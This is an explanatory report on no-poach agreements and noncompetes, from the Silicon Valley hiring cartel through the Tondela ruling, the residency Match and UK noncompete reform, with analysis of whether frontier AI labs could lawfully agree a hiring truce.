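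Jobs also used threats to get companies to join. In 2005 Adobe's chief executive, Bruce Chizen, proposed protecting only senior employees. Jobs replied that Apple's recruiters would then be free to approach everyone else at Adobe. Chizen immediately agreed to cover all employees.

In 2007 a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer, and Steve Jobs complained to Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive. Google fired the recruiter within an hour to make a "public example" of them. Jobs forwarded Schmidt's apology to a colleague, adding only a smiley face.

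Google sometimes went further than the ban on cold calls required. In 2006 it wanted to open an engineering centre in Paris and asked Jobs for permission to hire several engineers, most of whom had already left Apple. Jobs objected, and Google cancelled the centre.

At least two of the executives saw the legal danger. Schmidt wanted to share Google's do-not-call list verbally to avoid creating "a paper trail over which we can be sued later". Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, wrote that he had a handshake agreement with Schmidt and "would not like this broadly known".

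Otellini also sat on Google's board. Bill Campbell, Intuit's chairman, sat on Apple's board and advised Google. Alejandro Herrera-Caicedo, Jessica Jeffers and Elena Prager studied the court records and found that companies that shared directors or senior executives were more likely to make such agreements, according to NBER's *Overlap in Corporate Leadership Increases Collusion*.

### Facebook and Palm refuse

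The group could not stop companies outside it from recruiting its staff. Jobs asked Edward Colligan, the head of the phone maker Palm, to agree that Apple and Palm would not hire each other's employees, and threatened a patent lawsuit if he refused. Colligan answered that the proposal was "not only wrong, it is likely illegal".

In 2007 Brin told colleagues that Facebook, now Meta, was creating "a real retention problem", and Google began making counteroffers within an hour to anyone with a Facebook offer. In March 2008 Google discovered that Facebook was cold calling the engineers who kept Google's services running. Google's recruiting director suggested asking Facebook for a mutual ban on cold calling, paying the engineers more to stay, or aggressively recruiting Facebook's staff in return. Campbell wrote, "We have to get a truce," but Facebook refused.

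In 2010, after losing many more people to Facebook, Google raised the base salary of all its salaried employees by 10 percent and gave everyone a $1,000 bonus. It called this the "Big Bang". The raise shows that one determined outsider could force Google to raise pay for everyone, including people Facebook had never approached. The agreements had already ended by then, so the raise is not evidence of how they broke down.

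### Why the agreements were illegal

A whistleblower alerted the Justice Department, which began investigating in early 2009. The investigation became public that June, and the agreements ended. The department sued six of the companies in September 2010 and Lucasfilm in December.

It sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law that bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They usually follow the rule of reason, which means weighing an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. For a few kinds of agreement that almost always do harm, they apply the per se rule and treat the agreement as illegal without examining its effects. For example, two bakeries that fix the price of bread cannot defend themselves by proving that the price was fair.

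The US Department of Justice argued that the per se rule covered the no-poach agreements. It reasoned that companies compete to buy labour just as they compete to sell products, so dividing up workers is like dividing up customers. One precedent it cited involved two billboard companies that had agreed not to bid for each other's former sites. An appeals court upheld the criminal convictions even though the companies had divided up something they bought rather than something they sold.

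The per se rule has an exception for "ancillary" restraints, which a genuine joint project needs in order to work. Suppose Apple and Google had each assigned 20 engineers to design a chip together. Apple might have held back its best people for fear that Google would hire them, so a promise not to recruit any of the 40 engineers during the project could have made the project possible. A court would judge such a promise under the rule of reason, as courts have done with some hiring limits in sports leagues.

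Some of the companies worked together, but their agreements were much too broad for this exception. They covered every employee, had no end date, and were not tied to any project. The companies had also collaborated successfully with other firms without such agreements. Koh later found no document linking the agreements to a joint project, and Chizen admitted that Adobe's agreement with Apple was not limited to their shared work.

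The companies settled with the US Department of Justice without paying fines. For five years they could not make no-poach agreements or pressure others to make them. A recruiting ban for a joint project had to name the project, cover only employees expected to work on it, and have an end date. The department left Lucasfilm free to decide on its own not to recruit from a competitor, as long as it did not ask the competitor to do the same. A company's own hiring policy is not an agreement, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not forbid it.

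### The employees' lawsuit

Employees sued the seven companies in 2011. In 2013 Judge Lucy Koh let the case go ahead on behalf of their technical staff, about 64,000 people. Lucasfilm, Pixar and Intuit settled that year for a total of $20 million. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe offered $324.5 million to settle in April 2014, a month before the trial was due to start.

Koh rejected the offer that August, after one of the named employees, Michael Devine, objected that it was too low. The three companies that settled first, for $20 million, had paid 5 percent of the employees' total compensation. The other four had paid 95 percent, so at the same rate they would owe 19 times as much, or $380 million. Koh thought they should pay even more, because the employees' case had become much stronger since the first settlement.

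The employees' lawyers had reasons to accept less. Several pairs of companies had no agreement with each other, which made a single conspiracy harder to prove. The lawyers also worried that a jury would have little sympathy for well-paid engineers whose pay had risen in a weak economy. Koh had not yet decided whether to apply the per se rule, and she never had to, because the four companies raised their offer to $415 million, which she approved in 2015.

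With the earlier $20 million, the total came to $435 million, or roughly $6,700 per person before legal fees. The employees' expert had estimated their losses at $3.05 billion, seven times that total. If they had won that amount at trial, the law would have tripled it to more than $9 billion.

### What the agreements did to pay

Matthew Gibson, an economist at Williams College, made an independent estimate in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (2024), using salaries that employees had reported to the website Glassdoor. His *Policy Brief* (2021) explains the method as used in an earlier version of the work. The data cover 2007 to 2018. Gibson compared full-time employees at the seven companies and eBay, which also took part in a no-poach agreement, with those at other technology and film companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco appeared most often in the comparison group.

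Gibson tracked the pay gap between the two groups after 2009, adjusting for employer and job. The timing of the investigation that ended the agreements had little to do with salaries, so a narrowing gap would suggest that the agreements had been holding pay down. By 2012 the gap had closed. Gibson concluded that the agreements had reduced salaries by an average of 5.6 percent. The earlier version also estimated that stock bonuses were about 40 percent lower, though Glassdoor had much less data on them.

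The employees' expert counted 109,048 affected workers, including non-technical staff, who earned $52 billion over the five years. If the agreements lowered their pay by 5.6 percent, they would otherwise have earned about $55.1 billion (52 ÷ 0.944). The loss of $3.1 billion is about $28,000 per worker, the figure in the Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*.

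The estimate could be too high or too low. The data start two years after the first agreements, so they show the recovery in pay but not the original fall. Google's Big Bang came during that recovery and was a response to Facebook, so some of the gap might have closed even if the agreements had continued.

However, the companies in the comparison group may also have paid less, because they faced less competition from the eight. In a theoretical model by Gottfries and Jarosch (2026), wages fall by almost 5 percent across a whole local market when only two of ten employers collude. Gibson's comparison would not measure any loss that both groups shared.

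### The effect on innovation

The agreements may have helped the participating companies innovate. In *Anti-Poaching Agreements, Corporate Hiring, and Innovation*, Ferrés, Kankanhalli and Muthukrishnan (2022) compared these companies with similar ones and found that the participants innovated more during the agreements and less after the agreements ended. In a later article, Muthukrishnan explains that companies invest more in research when they expect key employees to stay. He adds that a large part of the financial gain went to senior executives.

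This is weak evidence about cause. Apple launched the iPhone and Google developed Android during those years, and both might have done so without any agreement. The study also measures the companies that colluded, not the startups and competitors that could not easily recruit from them. If Google kept an engineer who would have built something better at a startup, Google's record might improve while the field as a whole did worse.

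Studies of noncompetes, which restrict whole workforces, capture more of these losses. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) used changes in US state laws and found that companies spent more on research where noncompetes became easier to enforce, but inventors changed jobs less and produced fewer patents. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023) also found less innovation, especially of the most novel kind.

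These results suggest that no-poach agreements could slow progress in a field even while the companies that make them do well. But a noncompete restricts a worker from joining any competitor, while each Silicon Valley agreement covered two companies and mostly banned only cold calls. Nobody seems to have measured whether the agreements changed the overall pace of technological progress.

### Criminal cases and recent enforcement

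The Justice Department could have prosecuted the Silicon Valley companies but chose a civil case. In 2016 it warned employers that it would bring criminal charges over future no-poach agreements that were not part of a genuine collaboration.

The Justice Department lost its first criminal trial over a no-poach agreement. Prosecutors charged the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive, Kent Thiry, with agreeing with other companies not to recruit each other's employees. On 15 April 2022 a jury in Denver acquitted both defendants on all three counts, according to WilmerHale (2022), which represented DaVita. A day earlier, a Texas jury had cleared two managers of conspiring to lower the pay of physical therapy staff, as Jenner & Block's *Department of Justice Prosecutions in Employment-Related Antitrust Suits Fall Flat* reports.

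The DaVita verdict did not make no-poach agreements legal. The judge had refused to dismiss the charges, ruling that employers had enough warning that such agreements could be illegal per se. But he told the jury that prosecutors had to prove the defendants intended to divide the market. WilmerHale's *During a Difficult Week for the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division* (2022) quotes his instruction that evidence of benefits, or of a lack of harm, could help show what the defendants intended. Defendants can therefore use such evidence to argue that they did not intend to divide the market, but it would not excuse an agreement made for that purpose.

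Prosecutors lost again in 2023, when a judge in Connecticut acquitted six aerospace managers. The alleged agreement had so many exceptions that engineers could still move between the companies. Prosecutors have had some successes, including a guilty plea from a nurse staffing company in 2022 and a jury conviction for fixing nurses' wages in 2025.

In January 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC replaced the 2016 guidance. The new guidelines, which do not bind courts, repeat that no-poach agreements can be crimes and explain that an informal agreement can be illegal even if it never reduced anyone's pay.

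The FTC has since acted against agreements between a company and its customers. It alleged that Adamas, a building services contractor, had barred building owners and managers in New Jersey and New York City from hiring its workers without paying a significant penalty. The owners did not compete with Adamas for cleaning or concierge contracts, but they could compete with it for staff. Reed Smith's *FTC Takes Action Against B2B No-Poach Agreements* notes that the FTC relied on both Section 1 and its own power to stop unfair methods of competition. The final order bars Adamas from enforcing such terms. It dates from 12 February 2026 and lasts ten years, according to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm.

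### What a frontier lab would risk today

Damages would probably be much larger than in 2015, because AI researchers earn so much more. The table covers a hypothetical case in which several labs banned recruiting from each other for four years, affecting 2,000 researchers who would otherwise have earned $1 million a year each. It uses Gibson's estimate and the lowest and highest figures from the employees' expert, who calculated the effect separately for each company and year.

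| Reduction in pay | Researchers' loss over four years | Damages after tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 percent (expert's lowest) | $128 million | $384 million |
| 5.6 percent (Gibson) | $448 million | $1.3 billion |
| 20.1 percent (expert's highest) | $1.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

The real effect could be greater, since offers from rival labs account for more of a top researcher's pay than cold calls did for an engineer's in 2007. Each lab could also be liable for the whole amount if the others did not pay. But $1.3 billion is less than two weeks of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, and a rich lab might be willing to pay that much if it thought the agreement was important enough.

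Executives would find prosecution harder to accept. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million per count, and an individual faces up to ten years in prison. The government's record at trial suggests that a conviction would be far from certain, and a lab could try to persuade a jury that its purpose was safety. But written orders to fire recruiters, like those at Google, would make it much easier to prove that the labs intended to divide the market. The first company to report a conspiracy can usually escape prosecution, so each lab would also have to trust the others not to confess.

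States could still act against a lab that had settled with the federal government. California, where several frontier labs are based, has its own antitrust law with triple damages and a law against restraining people from working. In 2014, the state obtained $3.75 million from eBay over the company's agreement with Intuit. New Jersey investigated Adamas jointly with the FTC and got a separate commitment from the company to end its no-hire agreements, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general.

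## Football clubs, hospitals and sports leagues: hiring limits the law has allowed

The law has sometimes let employers limit hiring in ways that would normally be illegal. Portuguese football clubs may escape punishment for a no-poach agreement because they made it in an emergency, to protect the competition they play in. US hospitals got an exemption from Congress, and US sports leagues rely on bargaining with players' unions. Frontier labs have none of these protections today. Congress could give them an exemption, and their researchers could form a union, but the labs would find it very hard to use the football clubs' defence.

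### The football clubs' agreement of April 2020

On 12 March 2020 the Portuguese football league suspended its season because of COVID-19, with ten rounds left in each of its two divisions. Nobody knew whether play would resume, and many players' contracts ran only until 30 June. The league and the players' union discussed pay cuts but had not agreed on any by 7 April.

That day the First Division clubs agreed on a video call not to hire any player who ended his own contract because of the pandemic. Second Division clubs joined a day later. The league announced the agreement in press releases, whereas the Silicon Valley companies had kept theirs secret.

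The agreement lasted seven weeks, until Portugal's competition authority suspended it on 26 May. In 2022 the authority decided that the clubs had broken Portuguese and EU competition law. The clubs appealed, and the Portuguese court hearing the appeal asked the EU's highest court how to interpret EU law.

### The normal EU rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition either "by object" or by effect. An agreement restricts competition by object if it is harmful by its nature, so the authorities don't have to prove that it did any damage. This is similar to the per se rule in the United States, although EU courts always consider an agreement's context.

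The European Commission said in 2024 that no-poach agreements will generally be restrictions by object. Morgan Lewis' *Collusion in Labour Markets* (2026) lists several recent fines:

| Date | Who imposed the fine | On whom | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | European Commission | The food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo | €329 million |
| June 2025 | French authority | Engineering and IT consultancies | €29.5 million |
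| January 2026 | Romanian authority | Eight companies that hired specialised workers | €32.15 million |
| March 2026 | Portuguese authority | Two temporary employment agencies | €4.5 million |

The Delivery Hero and Glovo case was the Commission's first against a labour-market cartel. The companies had also exchanged sensitive information and divided up markets, so we can't tell from their fine how large a fine for a no-poach agreement alone would be. The maximum fine is 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be $5 billion for a lab with revenue of $50 billion.

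The Commission expects companies to protect themselves in less restrictive ways, such as enforcing confidentiality or using garden leave, in which a departing employee stays on the payroll for a time but may not work for anyone else.

### The ruling of 30 April 2026

According to the law firm Ashurst, *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), Case C-133/24, was the Court of Justice of the European Union's first ruling on a no-poach agreement that was not part of a larger deal. The court did not approve the clubs' agreement, and it held that such an agreement restricts competition by object unless its content, aims and context provide specific reasons to decide otherwise.

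The content of the no-poach agreement counted against the clubs. The court compared such agreements to deals in which competitors divide suppliers among themselves. Players lose bargaining power when other clubs refuse to hire them, even if the clubs never discuss pay.

The agreement's context and aims were more favourable to the clubs. The court said a pandemic does not in itself excuse a restriction, but it accepted that football clubs depend on each other in an unusual way. A league table means little if the richest club can take its rivals' best players ten matches before the end of the season. The Portuguese court could therefore find that the agreement aimed both to reduce competition for players and to protect competition on the pitch.

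The judges distinguished this from an agreement that restricts competition for a legitimate purpose unrelated to competition. Such an agreement can still be a restriction by object despite its purpose.

The Portuguese court must now classify the agreement. If it finds a restriction by object, the clubs can rely only on a narrow exemption for agreements that improve production or promote technical or economic progress. They would have to show that consumers got a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction was indispensable, and that it left enough competition in the market. If the court finds only a restrictive effect, the clubs can also argue that the agreement served the public interest by keeping the sporting competition fair, but they would have to prove that it was suitable, necessary and proportionate.

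It may be difficult to prove that the hiring ban was necessary. In May and June 2020 the league and the union agreed to extend expiring contracts to the end of the delayed season, which kept squads together without a ban. The extensions did not deal with players who walked out, but the EU judges noted that a player can have a valid reason to leave mid-season, such as unpaid wages, and the clubs' announcement mentioned no exception for such cases.

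*Tondela Ruling* (2026), a critical commentary, sums up the judgment as a ban on cartels "except if they are benign cartels". This overstates the exception, because the clubs could still lose.

#### Could frontier labs use the same defence?

Football clubs need opponents to sell tickets, but a frontier lab does not need strong rivals to sell its models. If Anthropic hired all of OpenAI's best researchers, customers would have less choice, but Anthropic could still sell Claude. The labs could argue that a hiring truce, a no-poach agreement made for safety, preserves competition by keeping weaker labs in business. A court would probably be sceptical, because companies in almost any industry could make the same argument. It would more likely treat safety as a legitimate purpose unrelated to competition.

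An emergency could put the labs in a position closer to the clubs'. After a serious accident, for example, several labs might stop training new models for 60 days and publicly promise not to recruit each other's idle staff during that time. Like the clubs' promise, theirs would be short, public and tied to a specific event. The competitive pressure to build advanced AI has no such end date, so a truce meant to weaken it would have to last for years.

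### How the Match assigns hospital residents

New doctors in the United States spend three to seven years training in hospitals as residents. By the 1940s hospitals were competing for them so hard that some made offers to students in their second year of medical school. In 1945 medical schools and other organisations agreed on a common date for offers. Hospitals then began to set very short deadlines, which forced students to accept or refuse an offer before hearing from other hospitals.

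The system now called the Match began in 1952. Roth (2026), in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, explains that it dealt with congestion in processing offers and acceptances. Roth is an economist who helped design the algorithm the Match has used since 1998.

Students rank the hospital programmes they would accept, and the programmes rank the students. In a simple version of the procedure, Ana and Ben both rank City Hospital first and Lakeside second, and each hospital has one place:

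1. The algorithm provisionally gives Ana the place at City.
2. It then tries Ben at City. City ranked him above Ana, so he takes the place from her.
3. Ana moves on to Lakeside. If someone whom Lakeside ranked lower is provisionally there, she replaces that person, who moves on to their own next choice.
4. When nobody has anywhere left to move, all the assignments become final.

Ana can rank City first without hurting her chance at Lakeside. The organisers' original algorithm penalised students who ranked an ambitious choice first. Students refused to use it and proposed their own, which the organisers adopted for the first Match, according to *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), a House Judiciary Committee staff report.

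The American Medical Association's *Largest Match Day on record* (2026) reports that 53,373 people registered for the 2026 Match, which offered 44,344 positions. The result binds both sides. If a student backs out, the Match can bar them for one to three years, or permanently. Participating programmes must try to fill all their positions through the Match or another national matching plan. A student therefore cannot use one hospital's offer to get a better one from another.

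The committee's staff blame the Match for residents' low pay. Residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, about half of what nurse practitioners earned, and more than 95 percent of hospitals paid all their new residents the same salary. These figures are consistent with the accusation but do not prove it, because residents are still in training and hospitals might pay them little even without the Match. Roth and the economist Muriel Niederle found in 2003 that specialties using a match for more advanced trainees paid them no less than specialties without one.

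### The residents' lawsuit and the law that ended it

In 2002 Paul Jung and other doctors sued the Match's operator, medical associations and teaching hospitals. They argued that the Match, together with accreditation rules and the sharing of salary data, held down and standardised residents' pay. In February 2004 a federal judge let the case go ahead against most of the defendants. By one estimate, the damages could have reached $9 billion.

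Two months later Congress protected the Match in a section of an unrelated law on pensions, without holding hearings. The section, which is now the U.S. Code's *Confirmation of antitrust status of graduate medical resident matching programs* (2024), does three things:

- It makes it lawful under federal and state antitrust law to run a residency match or take part in one.
- It bars federal courts from considering evidence about such participation in support of any antitrust claim.
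- It leaves hospitals open to lawsuits if they agree with each other on residents' pay.

The law also applied to cases already in court, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the doctors' lawsuit that August in *Jung v. Association of American Medical Colleges* (2004). The judge wrote that the doctors had won a significant victory and that "Congress now has snatched it away". An appeals court upheld the dismissal, according to Horty Springer's *Jung v. Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls* (2006). No court ever decided whether the Match would have been legal without the new law.

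#### Could Congress do the same for the labs?

Congress could write a similar exemption for frontier labs, and supporters of protecting AI safety agreements could cite the Match as a precedent. But the hospitals had a stronger case than the labs would. They had used the Match for half a century, and it solved a problem students had complained about. Congress noted in the law that about 85 percent of participating US students got one of their top three choices. A hiring truce would take job offers away from researchers without giving them anything similar in return.

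A matching system would not suit the labs' main competition either, which is for experienced researchers. The Match works because thousands of new doctors look for jobs at the same time and start together. Labs could hire new PhD graduates this way, but researchers such as Noam Shazeer and Lilian Weng can change jobs at any time of year.

Congress may also repeal an exemption. In April 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to repeal the hospitals' exemption, and Representative Victoria Spartz has introduced one in the House, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2026). Perleoni's *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption* reports that defenders of the Match warned at a May 2025 hearing that abolishing it could make residency placement disorderly and unfair. The bills would leave the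 Match in place but let residents sue again. Labs that relied on an exemption for a truce of many years would face the same risk.

### Drafts and salary caps in US sport

In a draft, the clubs in a league take turns choosing new players, and each player can then usually negotiate only with the club that chose him. A salary cap limits what a club may spend on its players. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took turns choosing researchers and agreed on a maximum payroll, they would almost certainly break antitrust law.

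Leagues can do these things largely because they bargain with players' unions. US labour law encourages employers and unions to settle pay and working conditions together, and several employers can bargain as a group only if they can agree on what to offer. Judges have therefore inferred that some of these agreements are exempt from antitrust law. Lawyers call this the nonstatutory labor exemption because Congress never wrote it into a statute.

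The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Pro Football, Inc.* (1996). After its agreement with the players' union expired, the National Football League (NFL) proposed that each club keep a squad of substitutes and pay each $1,000 a week. The union wanted the substitutes to negotiate their own pay. When the talks deadlocked, the clubs imposed the $1,000 salary, and the players sued.

The clubs won even though the union had never accepted the figure, because their agreement had grown directly out of the negotiations and concerned pay, which the law required them to bargain over. Employers therefore do not always need a union's consent to such an agreement, but they must have been bargaining with a union.

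Leagues have less protection when they act without bargaining. In 1978 a federal appeals court held that the NFL's 1968 draft, which took place before the league's first collective agreement with the players, had been illegal. Baseball has a separate antitrust exemption that is about a century old. Senator Dick Durbin proposed repealing it in November 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Introduces Legislation To Repeal MLB’s 100-Year-Old Antitrust Exemption* (2026).

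### The Kroger dismissal

In February 2026 a federal judge in Colorado applied the labor exemption to a no-poach agreement between two supermarket companies, Kroger and Albertsons. In January 2022 the companies were negotiating separately with the same union. Albertsons extended its agreement, but Kroger did not and faced a strike at 78 stores, a figure Fortune (2024) takes from a lawsuit by the state of Colorado. Kroger feared that strikers would take jobs at Albertsons. An Albertsons executive emailed his counterpart at Kroger that Albertsons did not intend to hire Kroger's workers.

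Valarie Morgan, a supermarket employee and union member, sued both companies. She argued that the agreement had weakened the union during the strike and led to lower pay. The companies replied that Albertsons had decided on its own whom to hire.

Judge Gordon Gallagher dismissed the case on 6 February, calling it "a dressed up labor dispute". A&O Shearman's *Grocery Store Chains Defeat Antitrust Claims Arising From Strike-Related No-Poach Agreement* (2026) explains that he considered the alleged agreement a direct response to the strike, inseparable from the bargaining and limited to the labour market. In an earlier case, an appeals court refused to apply the exemption to supermarket chains that had agreed to share revenue during a strike, partly because their agreement could affect the market for groceries.

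Gallagher left open a new lawsuit over conduct "sufficiently distant in time and in circumstances" from the bargaining, and he did not decide that no-poach agreements are harmless. His dismissal is under appeal. Tara Pincock, policy counsel at the Open Markets Institute, argues in *OMI Urges Appeals Court to Reject Immunity for Kroger-Albertsons No-Hire Agreement* that employers should not get "a free pass to stop competing" just because one of them faces a strike.

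### Could AI researchers bargain over a truce?

No frontier lab in the United States is known to bargain with a union over its researchers' pay, so the labs cannot use the labor exemption now. Researchers could form a union, and many already acted together when they signed the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI research, but signing a letter does not start collective bargaining. The labs could not set up a friendly union to approve a truce, because US labour law forbids employers to control unions. The law also gives supervisors no right to unionise, which could exclude many of the most sought-after researchers, since they direct other people's work.

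A union would probably want something in exchange for a limit on hiring. Players' unions have accepted drafts and salary caps in agreements that also guarantee minimum pay and often a share of the league's revenue. AI researchers might ask for a fixed share of computing power for safety work, or for the right to publish their concerns about a model. The few people who receive offers of $100 million would lose the most from such a limit, but their colleagues could outvote them.

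## Google DeepMind's noncompetes and California's ban on them

In Britain, a company can make its researchers harder to hire by putting noncompetes in their contracts. Google DeepMind has reportedly barred some UK staff from joining a competitor for up to a year after they leave. California voids such agreements, so researchers at the same company face different rules in London and Mountain View. Studies of US states suggest that noncompetes reduce job moves and pay, and probably innovation too. Well-known DeepMind researchers still left for Anthropic in 2026, although noncompetes may have delayed them.

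### DeepMind's terms

Business Insider reported the terms in April 2025, citing former employees. Staff working on the Gemini models often had six-month noncompetes, and some senior researchers had to wait a year. Google kept paying many of them during that time. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes the longest noncompetes as a year of paid garden leave.

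Garden leave bars an employee from all other work until the job ends, while a noncompete starts when the job ends and bars only work for competitors. A contract can contain both. A researcher who spends a three-month notice period on garden leave and then has a six-month noncompete could not start at OpenAI until nine months after resigning, unless the contract counts the garden leave towards the six months.

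Former staff complained mainly about the lost time. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one asked Business Insider. "That's forever in AI." Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week in despair about their notice periods and noncompetes. He urged people not to sign such contracts, though Microsoft stood to gain if DeepMind's staff could leave more easily. Google said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively.

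No court is known to have ruled on DeepMind's clauses. In English law, a noncompete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable, for example to protect trade secrets. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) gives the typical length as about six months and says that courts are likely to accept more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances. DeepMind's longest clauses are therefore near the limit. If Google's secrets lose most of their value in six months, a 12-month clause is hard to justify. Rapid progress in AI therefore weakens Google's legal case, but it also makes the wait more harmful to the researcher. Few employees will test this in court, because the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs.

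### California's ban

A California law from 1872 voids any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession or trade. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In 2008 the state's supreme court refused to add an exception for narrow or reasonable noncompetes. A researcher at Google's headquarters can therefore resign and start work at OpenAI immediately.

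Two more California laws took effect in January 2024. One makes it unlawful to put a noncompete in an employment contract, and required employers to tell current and recent staff that any existing clauses were void. The other applies the ban no matter where or when the employee signed the contract, and lets employees sue a company that tries to enforce a noncompete. A DeepMind researcher who moved from London to San Francisco might rely on the second law, but Google could still ask an English court to enforce an English contract, and it is unclear which side would win.

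Employers in California can still go to court to protect their secrets. In 2025 xAI accused a former engineer of taking confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI, and a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. An employer needs evidence against a particular person to get such an order, whereas a noncompete also delays people who have taken nothing.

### The abandoned federal ban

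In April 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have banned almost all noncompetes in the United States. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, ruling that the FTC had no power to make it. On 5 September 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, dropped its appeal. It opened a public inquiry into noncompetes and said it would challenge unfair ones case by case.

The law therefore still varies by state. In 2025, Florida began to allow noncompetes of up to four years for some highly paid employees. This matters less for AI than it might, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which bans noncompetes.

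### UK reform in 2026

In September 2026, 22 founders and executives of British technology companies signed an open letter calling for limits on noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave (Koopman, 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*). The startup Inherent Labs published the letter. Former DeepMind employees founded Inherent Labs, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

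On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a new law to stop noncompetes from hindering recruitment by "our most promising startups and scaling firms" (quoted in Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). He gave no timetable, and Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reports that employers learned little more from the Budget later that month. If the law helped only startups, it might not free a DeepMind researcher to join OpenAI or Anthropic.

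The government had already asked for views on four options, which would affect DeepMind's senior researchers very differently:

| Option | Likely effect on a researcher with a 12-month noncompete |
|---|---|
| A time limit, for example three months | The wait falls to three months |
| A complete ban | The wait disappears, unless Google uses garden leave instead |
| A ban below a salary threshold | None, because the researcher earns too much |
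| A ban below the threshold and a time limit above it | The wait falls to the time limit |

The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, backed the last option in its February 2026 response. It argued that high earners can negotiate better and more easily afford a few months without pay.

Companies could get around any of these rules. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects companies in the City of London to use garden leave more. Most workers would benefit, because they would at least receive a salary. DeepMind's researchers would gain little, since Google reportedly already pays many of them during their noncompetes, and their complaint is about how long they have to wait before joining a competitor.

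France, Germany and Italy require employers to pay people during a noncompete. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that this requirement is not among Britain's main options. It would hardly deter a frontier lab from using noncompetes. If Google paid ten departing researchers $2 million each to wait a year, the $20 million total would be about 0.01 percent of Alphabet's expected investment in 2026.

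### One employer's contract and an agreement between rivals

A year-long noncompete can restrict a researcher more than the Silicon Valley no-poach agreements did, which mostly banned only cold calls. Yet British courts may enforce the noncompete, even though prosecutors in several countries treat no-poach agreements as cartels.

One reason is that the employee is a party to a noncompete, so a candidate can read the contract and ask for more money in return or choose another employer. Pixar's animators could not do this with the agreement between Pixar and Lucasfilm, because they did not know it existed. A noncompete also leaves other companies free to compete for staff, for instance by offering contracts without one. When rivals agree not to recruit from each other, they remove that competition too.

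US antitrust law can apply to noncompetes because they are contracts that restrain trade, but courts judge them under the rule of reason. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also treats noncompetes differently from collusion between employers. It has taken action against companies that colluded on freelancers' pay, but it would let employers keep short noncompetes for their best-paid staff.

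The argument that employees consent to noncompetes is weaker in practice. In a 2022 survey for the British government, 90 percent of employees who knew about their noncompete before signing did not negotiate it, and about half said their employer had presented it as non-negotiable. A sought-after AI researcher has more bargaining power than most of these employees. But if every large employer uses noncompetes, even that researcher can't avoid one by choosing a different large employer. The founders' letter calls this "a classic collective action problem", because no company wants to drop its restrictions while its competitors keep theirs.

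### Michigan's accidental experiment

Comparing places with and without noncompetes can mislead. California has had more technology companies than most states for decades, so its engineers would probably change jobs more often even if noncompetes were legal there. A change of law within one state gives better evidence, especially if the reasons for it were unrelated to the job market.

Michigan made such a change in 1985, when its legislators passed a new antitrust law and, apparently by accident, repealed a 1905 ban on noncompetes. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to follow inventors from one employer to another. They compared Michigan with states that still did not enforce noncompetes, before and after 1985.

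Michigan's inventors became about 8 percent less likely to change employers, relative to the others. The fall was larger for inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field, as many frontier researchers do. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming allowed for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy. But patent records miss anyone who moved and never patented again, so the true effect could differ somewhat.

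In a later paper, Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming found that the new rule also drove inventors out of Michigan to states that did not enforce noncompetes. Inventors with the most-cited patents were especially likely to leave. Britain could lose AI researchers to California in the same way. For example, a DeepMind researcher might transfer to one of Google's California offices and leave the company from there.

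### Pay, start-ups and patents

Hawaii moved in the other direction in 2015, when it banned noncompetes for technology workers. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the ban raised job moves by 11 percent and the pay of new recruits by 4 percent. The Department for Business and Trade cites a study that found easier enforcement lowered earnings by up to 4 percent.

Noncompetes also seem to reduce the number of new companies. Using LinkedIn data, Jessica Jeffers found that when states made noncompetes easier to enforce, people founded fewer companies in knowledge-intensive industries, while existing companies invested more. The FTC estimated that its national ban would have increased the number of new businesses by 8,500 a year, or 2.7 percent.

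The findings on innovation are more mixed. A common argument for noncompetes is that a company will spend more on research and training if its staff cannot take the results to a competitor. Employers do seem to train people more where they can enforce noncompetes, by 14 percent in one study. The FTC also accepted that a ban might reduce research spending by as much as 8.1 percent, though it might not reduce it at all.

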